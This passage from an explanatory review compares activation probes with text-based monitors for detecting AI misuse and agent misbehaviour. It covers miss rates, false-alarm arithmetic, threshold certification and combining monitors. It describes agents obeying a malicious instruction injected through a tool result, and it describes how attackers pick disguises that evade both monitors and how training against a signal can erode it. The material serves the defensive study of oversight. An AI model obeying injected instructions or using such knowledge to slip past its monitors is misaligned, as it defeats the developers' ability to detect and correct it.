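Alfano and colleagues tried to make a probe accurate enough to work alone. Their Iris Cyber Probe, from November 2026, reads one layer of Beam and has about 350,000 trainable weights. It updates a summary of the conversation with each token, so it can raise its score when the user asks for help with an attack and lower it if Beam refuses. They compared the probe with three language models prompted to judge the same passages. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set.

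| Test | Probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught, 1% setting | 65% | 37% |
| Harmful passages caught, 5% setting | 93% | 73% |
| Conversations with harmful passages caught, 1% setting | 80% | 73% |
| Conversations with harmful passages caught, 5% setting | 94% | 93% |

The probe is much better than the text monitors at finding where in a conversation the harm occurs, which matters if the developer wants to interrupt the model there. It is only slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contains any harm, and at the 5% setting the difference almost disappears. The probe was also trained on labels made under the same policy that the tests used, while the text monitors had only a description of that policy.

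Text monitors raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and the text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%. The comparison is imperfect because the text monitors scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad, these rates would mean about 56 false alarms for every bad session with the probe, and at most 9 with a text monitor.

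The researchers also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had found against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The attacks were developed without the probe in place, so these figures don't show how well the probe would stop attacks designed to evade it.

### Watching the model instead of the user

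The systems from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all look for misuse by people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade for detecting misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning for its most capable models, but it also uses activations.

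Developers can't easily tell what such a system misses. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad and the cascade catches 90% of the bad runs, about 1 in 100,000 of the remaining runs is bad. Someone who read 10,000 of the remaining runs at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a bad one. Developers therefore have to estimate the miss rate largely from recorded incidents and staged attacks, both of which OpenAI uses. These may not resemble the misbehaviour that gets through.

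### What a score needs before it can raise an alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors in four settings. In one, an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B received a tool result containing a malicious instruction. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction, and Gao ran each case ten times.

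The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail this way when the few highest-scoring harmless runs, which determine a strict threshold, score above nearly all the harmful ones. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases, so the result is inconclusive by that standard, but missing all 38 is still meaningful evidence against the probe at this threshold.

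False alarms also build up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, then over n checks

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Checks on the same task tend to agree with each other, so the true figures may be lower. A developer still has to set the false-alarm limit for whole tasks, because a single false alarm can stop a user's work halfway.

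The threshold itself needs enough evidence behind it. Suppose a developer scores m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% sure of a given limit, the developer needs:

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

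A hundred steps from one task don't count as a hundred independent cases. In another of Gao's settings, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but the 23 independent harmless cases were too few to certify even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

The harmless tasks must also resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. In the Qwen test, two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao wants developers to settle details before testing, such as what counts as one task, when the monitor reads the activations and which text-based monitor it will be compared against. None of the four settings met the full standard, although in two of them, monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64% and 72% of bad cases with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to text monitors, and developers have no reason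 to hold them to a lower standard.

### When two monitors are better than one

In a cascade, the second monitor mostly removes false alarms. A developer who wants to catch more can instead run both monitors on everything and raise an alarm if either one does. The pair then misses a bad run only when both monitors miss it. If each misses a share m of bad runs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

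share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful runs, the share that both miss depends on the correlation between their misses (ρ). The pair misses 4% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20%, the same as one monitor alone, if they always miss the same runs (ρ = 1). If each monitor also flags 1% of harmless runs, the pair will flag about 2% when those errors are independent. To justify the second monitor, the pair therefore has to miss fewer harmful runs than a single monitor whose threshold is loosened to flag the same share of harmless runs.

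Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and Haiku classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku. McKenzie and colleagues had found a similar benefit from averaging on high-stakes conversations.

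This is encouraging, but two text classifiers trained on the same data are a weak baseline. A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure how often both monitors miss the same attack, which the formula requires. Some of their mistakes probably have a common cause, because Anthropic's probe was trained on labels assigned by another Claude-based classifier. If that classifier missed some kind of harmful request, the probe may have learned to miss it too.

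Attackers make the two monitors even less likely to be independent. Someone who tries hundreds of ways to disguise an attack will keep the ones that get past both, so a low correlation between the monitors on recorded attacks may not last once people know about the defence. Either signal can also stop being useful when developers train a model against it, though internal signals have sometimes stayed useful longer than textual ones.
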